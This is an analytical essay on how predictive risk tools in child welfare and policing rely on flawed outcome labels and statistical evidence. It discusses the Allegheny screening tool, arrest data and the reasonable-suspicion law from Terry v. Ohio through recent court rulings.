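*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), illustrates the effect of the household score with an invented family. The three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. Because the oldest child scores 18, the screener sees only that the family is high risk, not that the five-year-old scored 5. The protocol's two conditions need not apply to the same child. If the oldest were 17, the family would still qualify because the younger two are under 16.

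The county uses the highest score in the household because its staff had to assess every child there long before the tool existed, whichever child the caller named, and somebody should visit if any of them is in danger. But taking the maximum also makes high scores more common. Scores of 18 to 20 were defined to cover 15% of children in the past records, yet Vaithianathan and colleagues found that 24% of reports met the high-risk rule. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one score of 18 or more (1 − 0.85³). The real figure is lower because siblings share parents and records, but each additional child still gives the family another chance of crossing the cutoff.

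The effect differs by race. Using the developers' test data, the ACLU calculated that 33% of households with at least one member recorded as Black would be labeled high risk, compared with 20% of other households. When the auditors looked at children's individual scores, most scores were about equally common in both groups. Much of the gap therefore comes from combining the scores of children in the same household. Household size does not fully explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

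The county cites contrary evidence from a 2023 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. In a separate evaluation, Stanford researchers also found a smaller gap in investigations, but that result was not statistically significant.

These findings are compatible with the audit's. Before the county had the tool, screeners investigated Black children more often than white children with the same score, so a tool can flag more Black households and still reduce that difference. But investigating children with the same score at the same rate is fair only if they are in equal danger. If the label exaggerates the danger to Black children, a Black child who scores 19 is in less danger than a white child who scores 19.

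### Whether removal measures harm

Allegheny County now describes its score as estimating "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years" (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, undated web page). The department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) gives the predicted outcome as foster care placement. The predicted outcome does not seem to have changed along with the description, because the county wrote in April 2024 that every version after the first predicts only removal, which it described as safety issues so serious that a judge will order the child out of the home.

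Harm and removal often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a father beats his son and nobody finds out, the boy counts as a negative. So does a girl hurt by her mother's boyfriend, if the mother throws him out and the court lets the girl stay at home. A court may also remove an uninjured child because it expects an injury. If county services succeed in helping a family, the records show only that no removal took place.

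The ACLU objects that the tool predicts the agency's own future actions. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that a judge decides on removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that caseworkers produce the label themselves, but a less convincing defence of the data, because judges rule only on families that come before them and county workers collect much of the evidence. If those workers examine some families more closely than others, even a scrupulous judge will remove more children from the families they examine closely.

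The auditors also point out a feedback loop. The tool influences which families the county investigates, an investigation can lead to removal, and removals become the labels for the next version. Investigators who are not shown the score cannot treat a family more harshly for scoring 20. This weakens the loop but does not end it, because the score has already affected whether they visit.

Another mismatch between the label and the screener's decision comes from the training data. The developers trained the model on families the county had investigated, so the score estimates how likely removal is if the county investigates. A screener deciding whether to send someone also needs to know what will happen if nobody goes. The first version of the tool had a second model roughly for that purpose, which predicted whether someone would report the child again after the county declined to investigate.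 Screeners saw the higher of the two scores.

Vaithianathan and colleagues had good reasons for dropping this second model. It often gave high scores to children whose parents were fighting over custody or whose families attracted repeated calls about the same thing. Reporting was also the most racially unequal stage of the process, so a model that predicted new reports gave too much weight to Black children. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records, the second model added nothing to the placement model. New reports were a bad label, but dropping the model that predicted them left only the placement model, which predicts what follows an investigation.

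### The case for the label

The developers recognized that removal is not the same as harm. They write that the true rate of maltreatment is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine, and that there are "valid concerns" about a model trained on what the system does. The county adds that a usable label has to be independent of the system and not too rare. Deaths and near-deaths are independent of the system but far too rare for a model to learn from. In the developers' analysis, the chance of a death or near-death rose by about 0.07 in 1,000 with each extra point on the score, so going from the lowest score to the highest would add little more than one such case per 1,000 children.

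So they trained on removals and then checked the scores against visits to the children's hospital that treats most of the county's children, an outcome the county does not control. For each type of visit, they calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a visit after a high-risk report divided by the odds after any other report. A ratio of 1 would mean that the high-risk flag was unrelated to that type of visit. They included cancer as a placebo because abuse does not cause it.

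| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

This is evidence for the label. Children in high-risk reports get hurt more often, and the overall figure for cancer is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

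The columns by race support a weaker conclusion, without the word "only." Every injury ratio is lower for Black children, so the flag is less informative about physical harm in the group that is flagged most often. Among the other children, the placebo test fails. Their ratio for cancer is higher than their ratio for injury from abuse, and the confidence interval for cancer (1.16 to 2.43) excludes 1. Because cancer is so rare in children, this result may be due to chance, but it may also mean that the score partly reflects how much contact a family has with hospitals and public services.

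Before it launched the tool, the county also commissioned an ethical review from two outside academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. The review appears in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Dare and Gambrill approved the tool, subject to conditions such as staff training and continued monitoring. Their main argument is that the tool should be compared with unaided screeners, because screeners have to make decisions every day with or without a score. A critic therefore has to show that the tool makes more mistakes, or worse ones, than screeners make without it.

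Screeners had often chosen poorly which children to investigate. The developers found that screeners had investigated 48% of the children whom the model ranked lowest, though a court removed only 1% of those children from their homes within two years. They had declined to investigate one in four of the children whom it ranked highest. However, these figures measure the screeners' mistakes by the same disputed label.

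Dare and Gambrill knew that biased records could distort the scores, and compared the problem with policing. If police stop young black men too often, a model trained on those stops will recommend still more stops, which do nothing to correct the error. In Allegheny, a high score leads to a home visit, where a professional can discover that the family is fine or offer help if it isn't. They had some evidence for this. Screeners became more inclined to close the cases of Black children when a county rule required them to arrange a visit, as it did for children under seven.

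The contrast is sound but incomplete. A false positive at this stage puts a family through an investigation, which is much less serious than losing a child, though the reviewers warn against understating the burden. But a visit can also turn up something that leads to removal, and the case then becomes another positive label. Using "the most accurate predictive instrument" is also open to the ethical objection that it may be the most accurate at predicting the wrong outcome, although the reviewers write that they can hardly imagine an ethical objection.

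### Two years and imminent danger

Even if the county trained its model on a perfect record of harm, the score would still not measure imminent danger, because of the time window.

Courts take the word "imminent" seriously. In Nicholson v. Scoppetta (2004), New York's highest court held that danger must be "near or impending, not merely possible" to justify removing a child. A judge also has to consider whether help could reduce the danger and how much harm the removal itself would do. Pennsylvania's Juvenile Act lets police take a child into custody if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the child is in imminent danger from his or her surroundings and that removal is necessary. (Private companies use the word too: OpenAI has made imminence part of its test for reporting users to the police.)

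In one invented family, the parents drink, the house is chaotic, and a child has a 40% chance of serious harm over the next two years, spread evenly over that time. In another, a violent ex-partner who knows the address leaves jail on Friday. The child has a 10% chance of serious harm within the week, and almost none after that because the family is about to move away. A model with a two-year window correctly scores the first family at 40% and the second at 10%. It therefore ranks the first family higher, although the second is more urgent, with a 10% chance of harm in the coming week compared with about 0.5% in the first.

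Developers cannot easily fix this by shortening the window. If only removals within a week counted, the Allegheny records would contain few positive cases, and many of them would reflect how fast the court worked. A two-year window provides enough examples, but the model then learns nothing from the timing of removals within those two years. The Allegheny model does include one feature about urgency. Staff classify what a caller alleges, and one of the categories is "Imminent Risks". The model uses this yes-or-no feature, along with more than a hundred others, to predict removal at any time in the two years.

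The focus on long-term risk was partly deliberate. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, the designers wanted screeners to think about future harm to the child instead of whether a report met the current definition of maltreatment. This policy is defensible because neglect often harms children slowly, and a screener who considers each call in isolation may dismiss ten minor reports that together describe a child in trouble. The law also does not require imminent danger before the county investigates, since an investigation needs less justification than a removal. But the score should not be used to judge whether a child is in immediate danger. The county has kept the two questions somewhat separate by hiding the score from investigators. In an early study of the tool, screeners also rated the present threat to the child's safety separately from the longer-term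 risk.

Other agencies have confused the two. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, studied the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a questionnaire that caseworkers fill in during an investigation and that more than 30 US states have adopted. Its designers meant it to estimate whether maltreatment would recur in the long run, but the caseworkers who used it were trying to establish whether abuse or neglect was happening now.

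Saxena, Moon and colleagues go further in a later paper, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), arguing that no estimate made at a single moment gives a complete picture of a family, because dangers and protections keep changing. This is probably right, but it applies equally to a caseworker's judgment on a single visit. It is a good reason to recompute the score whenever something changes, as Allegheny does with each new report, but a weaker reason not to use a score.

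### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Criminal justice has a similar problem. A judge who consults a risk tool wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but the tool predicts whether police will arrest the defendant again within a set period, because the databases record arrests.

It matters less than one might expect that police miss many crimes. If they solved 30% of crimes everywhere, a tool trained on arrests would give probabilities that were too low but would still rank people correctly. The damage comes from unequal enforcement. Suppose that prisons release 1,000 people into each of two districts, and that the same number in each commit one crime within two years. Police in the North district solve half of these crimes, and police in the South solve a fifth. (The figures are invented.)

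| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who commit a crime | 300 | 300 |
| People whom police arrest | 150 | 60 |
| Re-arrest rate in the data | 15% | 6% |

A model that includes district as a feature will score people in the North two and a half times as high on average as people in the South, although they are no more likely to offend. If a parole board sets a cutoff at a 10% chance of re-arrest, someone in the North reaches it with a 20% chance of offending, while someone in the South reaches it only with a 50% chance. The board is then applying two cutoffs while believing it applies one. If it checks the scores against later arrests, it will still find them perfectly calibrated.

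Many researchers prefer arrests for violent crime as a label, since police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders more often. This was mostly because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Police may put fewer resources into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents with long experience of bad policing may be less willing to cooperate.

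The bias in arrest data therefore seems to depend on the offence. There is ample evidence that arrest data make Black defendants look more dangerous than they are for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for suspects, but the data may make them look less dangerous than they are for robbery and assault. Fogliato and colleagues add that tools trained on arrests may severely underestimate reoffending in some groups, such as sex offenders. They could not correct the bias with the same data, because police records leave out crimes that nobody reports.

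### When people supply the label

An agency that distrusts its records could instead ask people to label past cases, but the result depends on what it asks them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, rules about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. The dog rules, for example, might prohibit large dogs. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and had 20 online workers label every item in each of two ways.

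One group saw only factual questions, such as whether the dog in the picture was large. If a worker said yes to any of the three features, the researchers counted the item as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Since the rule depended entirely on the features, the two methods should have given the same labels.

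The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation was on average 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and under 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The difference was largest for borderline items. Among the meals that divided the workers most, 63% received significantly different labels from the two groups. Telling the first group more about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

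Models trained on the factual labels were also harsher. When the researchers tested them against direct judgments of whether items broke the rule, these models produced more false positives than models trained on such judgments. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it would from discarding between half and 95% of the training data.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who know they are judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly finding one may make a dog's owner lose their home, while wrongly calling a dog large seems harmless. The effect may be quite different in size for social workers judging parents than for online workers judging photographs of lunch. But a child welfare agency might naturally adopt the method that failed, paying people to mark old case files for an untidy house, an empty fridge or a child left alone, and then treating any marked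 file as neglect. If social workers behave like the participants, a model trained on these files would flag neglect in homes where the same people, asked directly, would not find it.

### Finding a bad label in an audit

Developers usually publish accuracy and calibration figures, which compare the score with the label and so do not show whether the label itself is bad. The parole board's tool would have passed both tests. To detect a bad label, auditors need information that did not come from the label.

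The best check is to test whether the score predicts an outcome outside the agency's control equally well for different groups, as the Allegheny developers did with hospital records. A placebo outcome such as cancer is worth including because it can show that a score tracks something broader than the danger in question. Auditors should report the placebo result for each group, since the failure among children who are not Black does not show in the overall figure for Allegheny.

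A label is also suspect if its rate changes when policy changes. After Allegheny introduced the tool, the share of discretionary investigations that led the county to open a case for services fell by 20%. The share also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, where the tool played no part, so the Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributes the decline to other changes in policy and practice. If the developers had used case openings as their label, the number of positive cases would have fallen by nearly a fifth even though no child had become safer. Auditors can ask the agency for a list of policy changes during the training years and look for jumps in the label at those dates.

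It also helps to read the files of people with high scores. Allegheny's screeners could tell without statistics that something was wrong with the first version, because they kept seeing custody disputes near the top. Saxena and colleagues more systematically compared risk ratings from the Washington questionnaire with the notes on the same cases. In 31.5% of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the questionnaire recorded no such risk. Neither source is automatically right. A caseworker may rate sexual abuse as a high risk on the form because it happened, and write in the notes that there is no continuing danger because the mother has acted to protect the child. But an auditor who finds this much disagreement knows that the form and the notes record different things.

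The most direct way to test a score against a standard such as imminent risk is to ask people the legal question. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that users of a model at least test it on labels from people who judged whether the rule applied. A county could give experienced workers a sample of old reports, with the scores and later outcomes hidden, and ask whether each child was in imminent danger on the day of the call. Auditors should begin with the reports where the workers answer yes but the score is low.

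## Choosing the evidence: reasonable suspicion and predictive policing

An agency that has found a good label must still decide which facts its model may use. Developers usually keep whatever features improve accuracy, but US law restricts the kind of evidence that can justify stopping someone on reasonable suspicion, however well that evidence predicts crime.

### What Terry v. Ohio requires

One afternoon in October 1963, a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden noticed two men taking turns to walk past a shop window, look in and come back to talk. Together they made about a dozen trips, and a third man briefly joined them. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery. He asked their names, got a mumbled answer and patted down one of them, John Terry, who had a pistol in his coat.

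In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search although McFadden lacked probable cause for an arrest. It required "specific and articulable facts" that justify the intrusion when combined with reasonable inferences from them. The facts must be specific, like the trips past the window. The officer must be able to state them, so that a judge can ask about them later and the person stopped can offer another explanation. They must also give grounds, at the moment of the stop, to suspect this particular person. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) gives an extreme example of evidence that fails the last requirement. Even if police know that nine out of ten men on a block are selling drugs, they may not stop any one of them on that basis alone.

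Facts that are not incriminating individually can together create reasonable suspicion. In United States v. Sokolow (1989), drug agents stopped a man who had paid for his plane tickets with a roll of $20 bills, flown from Honolulu to Miami for only two days and checked no luggage. Innocent people do all of these things, but the Supreme Court found them suspicious enough together to justify the stop. They also matched a "drug courier profile," a list of traits that agents used to pick out smugglers. The Court said that the agent had to state the factors, and that their appearance in a profile did not make them weaker evidence. By the same reasoning, an officer may rely on facts that a model also uses, but an officer who can state only the score has a much weaker case.

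### A car that is probably carrying drugs

Berman imagines an officer who pulls over a car for rolling through a stoplight. The computer in the squad car reports that, according to a model that is accurate 80% of the time, the car is likely to contain drugs. The officer opens the trunk and finds them. (Searching a trunk requires probable cause rather than reasonable suspicion, but both require suspicion of a particular person.)

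"Accurate 80% of the time" could mean that the model classifies 80% of cars correctly or that 80% of the cars it flags contain drugs. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 cars carry drugs, and that the model correctly classifies 80% of the cars with drugs and 80% of those without. It flags 8 of the 10 cars with drugs and 198 of the 990 without, so fewer than 4% of the flagged cars contain any. A court could reject that alert because it is a poor prediction. The example is a test of principle only if the second meaning is intended.

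Berman would reject the alert even then. Berman considers accuracy necessary, because it keeps police from searching innocent people, but not sufficient at any level. Requiring evidence about what someone has done also protects autonomy, since people can then avoid police attention by how they behave. It protects procedural fairness too, because a person can dispute a claim about their conduct. If police search a student's room because a model has linked his age and grades to marijuana use, he has nothing to dispute, since the facts about his age and grades are true.

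Courts treated statistics this way long before such models existed, and philosophers have argued about the reasons for decades. In the gatecrasher puzzle, a rodeo sells 499 tickets but finds 1,000 people in the stands. The chance that a given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, and a civil plaintiff normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win a lawsuit against a spectator picked at random. If they could win that lawsuit, they could win one against each of the 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. In another version, a blue bus runs a driver off the road in a city where one company owns 80% of the blue buses. Courts routinely refuse even to send such a case to a jury.

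One common explanation is that the rodeo's figures would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. A guard who says he saw the spectator climb the fence may be mistaken, but he probably would not have seen him climbing if the spectator had bought a ticket. Terry's pacing was the same kind of evidence as the guard's testimony, because a man waiting for a bus would probably have behaved differently. We can use the same test to sort a model's features. A driver's age and home district are the same whether or not there are drugs in the trunk, but a series of overnight trips along a smuggling route may well be related to drugs.

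The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that all evidence rests on generalisation. He gives the example of a town that bans pit bulls because they attack people more often than other breeds do. Owners of gentle pit bulls would rather the town ban only dogs that have bitten someone, but that rule also generalises, since some dogs that have bitten will never do so again and some that have not will bite later. McFadden, too, relied on a belief about what men who keep looking into shop windows tend to do next. Schauer concludes that there is no reason to avoid accurate generalisations.

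Berman accepts much of this, and says that calling evidence "individualized" is more a legal conclusion than a description of fact. But Berman argues that the two dog laws differ in more than degree, because the town can enforce the breed ban without knowing anything a dog has done.

Schauer is probably right about the logic of evidence, but that does not mean the law should treat all accurate generalisations alike. A legal system can prefer those based on conduct, because people can control their conduct and answer for it, even if this means catching fewer criminals. That preference is a strong objection to a score made from age, address and acquaintances, but a weaker one to a score made from recent behaviour that an officer can describe in court.

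### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List. The model behind it, from the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated a person's risk of being murdered by counting how many people in two groups were later killed: those arrested with that person, and those arrested with anyone in the first group. The model counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight.

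These inputs all describe other people. The Supreme Court had held in Ybarra v. Illinois (1979) that merely being near people whom police suspect of crime does not justify a search, so the list could hardly have given police reasonable suspicion for a stop. The list's stated purpose was prevention, but the department gave its district commanders almost no guidance on how to use it.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation. The police would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people with links to homicide victims, weighting them to resemble those on the list in age, arrest history and other respects. Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to have a recorded contact with police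 and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This last figure comes from nine arrests in one group and five in the other, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The police attributed the higher arrest rate to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting, although the model was meant to predict who might be murdered.

The people on the list were in unusual danger. Three of the 426 were murdered within a year, a rate of 0.7%, which is 233 times the rate for Chicagoans without a criminal record. But the other 423 were not, and more than 99% of the victims of the city's 405 homicides that year were not on the list.

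Later versions used more information about the person. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the last two, which estimated the chance that someone would shoot or be shot in the next 18 months. Their inputs included age at latest arrest, earlier shootings in which the person was a victim, and arrests for violence or weapons. Everyone police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the department had no identification number for victims.

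According to the developers, 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that is right, the later version predicted much better than the first, but it is still poorly suited to justifying a street stop. The 29% includes people who were shot, and being at risk of getting shot is not a crime. Spread evenly over 18 months, it also amounts to about a 1 in 1,900 chance on any given day. Someone at high risk may carry a gun far more often than that, but the score does not show on which days.

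The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who left a gang in 2016 could have kept the same score for more than two years. The scores also included arrests that never led to a conviction. This is especially worrying because people police visited under a related programme could face harsher charges if arrested again. All officers could look up the scores, which also appeared in arrest reports, but many did not know what they meant. One district commander guessed that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16.3% as members. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

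### Los Angeles's points

Operation LASER, which the Los Angeles Police Department began in 2011, used a points system that an officer could calculate by hand. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives the original formula. A person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun, and any violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. The department's documents did not define that phrase, but staff said it meant an interview card from an incident involving a gun.

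Each police area listed the 12 people with the most points as Chronic Offenders. Because the number was fixed, the score needed to make the list depended on how other people in the area scored. Someone with ten points might make the list in a quiet area, while someone with twenty might not in a violent one. Police contacts also added points, so officers who sought out people on the list may have recorded more contacts with them and raised their scores further.

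The department recognised that points did not amount to reasonable suspicion, and its bulletin about each listed person warned that the contents could not justify a stop without additional specific facts. This was legally correct, but such a warning may not restrain officers much. Goel, Perelman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data* that an officer with a little imagination can almost always find an acceptable reason to stop someone, even if it is only that he looked nervous. An officer who has read the bulletin knows whom to watch and can supply the additional facts afterwards.

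Most people on the list had few or no contacts with police, and officers often reported looking for someone without success. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General also found that areas chose people inconsistently, and it usually could not tell whether the programme had led to a particular stop or arrest. Courthouse News reported that the department then said it would stop collecting information on the people it considered most likely to commit crimes.

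### Forecasting places

The department also used software that forecast where crime would happen, which raises fewer legal difficulties because police need no suspicion of anyone to drive down a street. The method borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes 150 metres on a side and estimates the rate of crime in each box *n* at time *t*:

λ<sub>n</sub>(*t*) = μ<sub>n</sub> + Σ θω*e*<sup>−ω(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>

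The first term, μ<sub>n</sub>, is the box's usual crime rate over the past year. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the box, where *t*<sub>i</sub> is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. A burglary from last night therefore raises the estimate more than one from last month.

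Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the method in three Los Angeles police divisions. The software and a human analyst each marked 20 boxes on a map for every shift, and a daily random draw decided which map the officers got. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. In the parts of the study that compared accuracy, the software's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. Patrols that followed the software reduced crime by an estimated 7.4% on average. The estimated effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

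Because it used random assignment, this study is better evidence than exists for either city's list of people. But as Saunders and colleagues note, some of its authors had developed the software. Independent confirmation was hard to get. The inspector general found that officers spent fairly little time in the marked boxes and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the crime figures. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reports the same difficulty. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, the commercial version of the software, in 2020.

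A forecast about a place can still become evidence against a person. In Illinois v. Wardlow (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a "high-crime area" cannot justify a stop alone but can help justify one, for instance if the person also runs from the police. Presence in an area is the sort of group fact Berman objects to, so the law on stops already allows some evidence of this kind.

### What officers call a high-crime area

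The Court did not define "high-crime area," and judges usually accept an officer's claim that a stop took place in one. In *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, Grunwald and Fagan (2019) examined how officers used the term in more than two million stops in New York between 2007 and 2012. After each stop, the officer had to fill in a form with about 20 boxes for possible reasons, including a high incidence of crime in the area. The researchers matched the forms with crime figures and census data.

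Officers ticked the box for a high-crime area in 57% of stops, more often than any other box. In 98% of the city's census block groups, which average about a twentieth of a square mile, they ticked it in at least 30% of stops. Actual crime rates explained only about 1% of the variation in whether they ticked it. Officers working in the same parts of the city also differed in how often they used it. Roughly a quarter ticked it in about 25% of their stops, while another 40% did so in more than 75%.

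An area's racial makeup predicted whether officers ticked the "high-crime area" box better than its crime rate did. The chance of a tick rose more from an area with almost no Black residents to one where all residents were Black than from the safest area in the city to the most dangerous. When other stated reasons were the same, stops with the box ticked were less likely to lead to an arrest or turn up a weapon. Grunwald and Fagan suspect that officers add the claim to make their weakest stops look lawful.

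The 1% figure may sound more damning than it is, because statistical models often explain little of the variation in a yes-or-no choice even when the cause is real. The other findings do not depend on it. Officers also completed the forms afterwards, so the data show how they justified stops rather than what they were thinking when they made them. For this purpose that is no great weakness, since the justification is what a court would hear. (Fagan had been an expert witness for people who sued the city over its stops.)

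A crime forecast looks quite good compared with this, because it covers one small box instead of a whole precinct and a defence lawyer can check it against later records. But it would still have to forecast the crime the officer suspects. The Los Angeles trials forecast offences such as burglary and car theft, and a high risk of those is little evidence that a pedestrian is carrying a gun.

### The chance of finding a weapon

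The strongest argument for using numbers is that they can test officers' suspicions. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) estimated the stop-level hit rate for many New York stops. This rate is the likelihood that a stop would turn up a weapon, given only what the officer could have known beforehand.

They began with 2.9 million stops from 2008 to 2012 and kept the roughly 760,000 in which the officer had recorded suspicion of criminal possession of a weapon. Limiting the study to one suspected crime let them label each stop clearly, by whether the officer found a weapon. That outcome depends much less on the officer's discretion than an arrest does.

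They used as features everything on the form that came before the stop. This included the time, the precinct, whether the stop was in public housing or on public transit, how long the officer had watched, the person's age, sex, race and build, and the reasons the officer had ticked. They added a local hit rate, the share of nearby weapon stops that had succeeded in the previous year. They weighted each of these earlier stops by *e*<sup>−*d*²/2</sup>, where *d* is its distance in kilometres, so a stop one kilometre away counted about 61% as much as one on the same spot, and a stop three kilometres away about 1% as much.

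The model then turned these features into a probability:

*P*(weapon) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *z* is a weighted sum of the features and of every pair of features, so the same reason can carry different weight in different places. "Suspicious clothing," for example, lowered the estimate sharply in one Brooklyn precinct. The model had 7,705 variables in all. The researchers trained it on about 301,500 stops from 2009 and 2010, then used it to score about 288,000 unseen stops from 2011 and 2012. Given one stop that produced a weapon and one that did not, the model ranked the first higher 83% of the time. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, overall and by race and precinct.

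| People stopped | Share found with a weapon | Share of stops with less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.5% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 3.6% | 34% |
| White | 11% | 19% |
| All | 3% | 43% |

In 43% of the scored stops, officers who said they suspected a weapon had less than a 1% chance of finding one. Most of the weapons they found were knives. The chance of finding a gun was below 1% in 95% of stops.

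Some of the differences in the table arise because officers stopped people on less evidence in high-crime areas, particularly in public housing, and many Black New Yorkers live in those areas. To separate the effect of location from that of race, the researchers used the model to re-estimate the probability for each stop of a Black person as if the person had been white, keeping everything else the same. The average rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. Location therefore accounts for much of the gap, but officers also seem to have stopped Black people on weaker evidence than white people in similar situations.

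With the same estimates, police could have found half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest probabilities. A much simpler score did nearly as well, finding half of the weapons with 8% of the stops, and unlike the full model it does not use race. Officers would add three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for sights or sounds of criminal activity, then compare the total with a cutoff for the area. "Furtive movements," a reason officers often gave for stops, earned no points. The cutoffs tended to be higher in high-crime neighbourhoods because officers there had made so many fruitless stops. The score would therefore require more evidence in those neighbourhoods, whereas under Wardlow a high-crime area makes a stop easier to justify.

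The model learned only from people whom officers had already chosen to stop, so police cannot use it to pick suspects out of a crowd. Goel and colleagues propose it only as a second check, after an officer has found someone suspicious in the usual way. Officers may also have noticed things that the form did not record, so the model may underestimate the evidence for some stops. The researchers reply that the law requires officers to be able to state their reasons, and that the police department designed the form to record those reasons.

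That reply is persuasive about missing facts, but less so about the facts on the form, which are officers' own judgments. Officers may apply "suspicious object" differently depending on whether a white man or a Black man is holding the object. Grunwald and Fagan found that officers used another box on the same form with little regard to the facts. If courts began to rely on the score, officers would soon learn that a "suspicious bulge" is worth a point and "furtive movements" are not. The figures come from a period when officers had no reason to tick boxes to affect a score, so the model would need regular checks against what officers found.

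A low hit rate also does not prove that a stop was illegal. Courts have refused to say what percentage amounts to reasonable suspicion, and Goel and colleagues leave that question to the courts. Police sometimes defend unproductive stops by saying that they deter people from carrying weapons. But officers did not give deterrence as their reason on the form, and an effective search can still be unlawful.

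Berman's argument can be reconciled with the stop-level hit rate if accuracy is necessary for suspicion but not sufficient. A very low probability of a hit is then a good reason to doubt a stop, but a high one cannot justify a stop by itself. A police department could bar officers from stopping anyone who scores below a cutoff and still require them to state specific facts about anyone they stop above it.

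### Court rulings since 2020 and the EU ban

Kansas v. Glover (2020), which the Supreme Court decided three months after Berman's article appeared, weakens part of the article's argument. A deputy ran the licence plate of a pickup truck and learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked. He stopped the truck without having seen the driver do anything wrong or checked who was driving. The Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one, because it is reasonable to assume that the owner of a car is usually the person driving it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, warning that the ruling would allow stops based on little more than a demographic profile.

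Under the ruling, a database entry and a generalisation can be enough for reasonable suspicion. But the entry was about this truck and its owner, and if he was driving, he was committing the offence at that moment. The Court added that other facts could defeat the assumption that the owner was driving, for instance if he was in his sixties and the deputy could see a woman in her twenties at the wheel. A risk score is seldom so closely connected to a particular offence, and there is seldom such an obvious way to rebut it.

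Courts have dealt more directly with alerts from ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunshots and estimates where they came from. In United States v. Rickmon (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving the scene of an alert in Peoria, Illinois. Emergency calls had also reported shots, and there was little other traffic. The court doubted that a single alert would have been enough by itself. In State v. Nimmer (2022), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a stop in Milwaukee where officers arrived within about a minute, found only one person there and saw him turn away and reach for his side.

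An alert of this kind identifies a time and place but no person, which is the opposite defect from Chicago's list of people. In both cases, the officers had to supply the missing information from what they saw.

The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, required that step in United States v. Curry (2020). Officers had heard gunshots near a housing project, reached a nearby field within a minute and stopped several men who were walking away. A majority held that the stop was unlawful because nothing connected those particular men to the shots. One dissenter defended predictive policing as a way to protect poor neighbourhoods, while one judge in the majority criticised it as unproven and racially biased.

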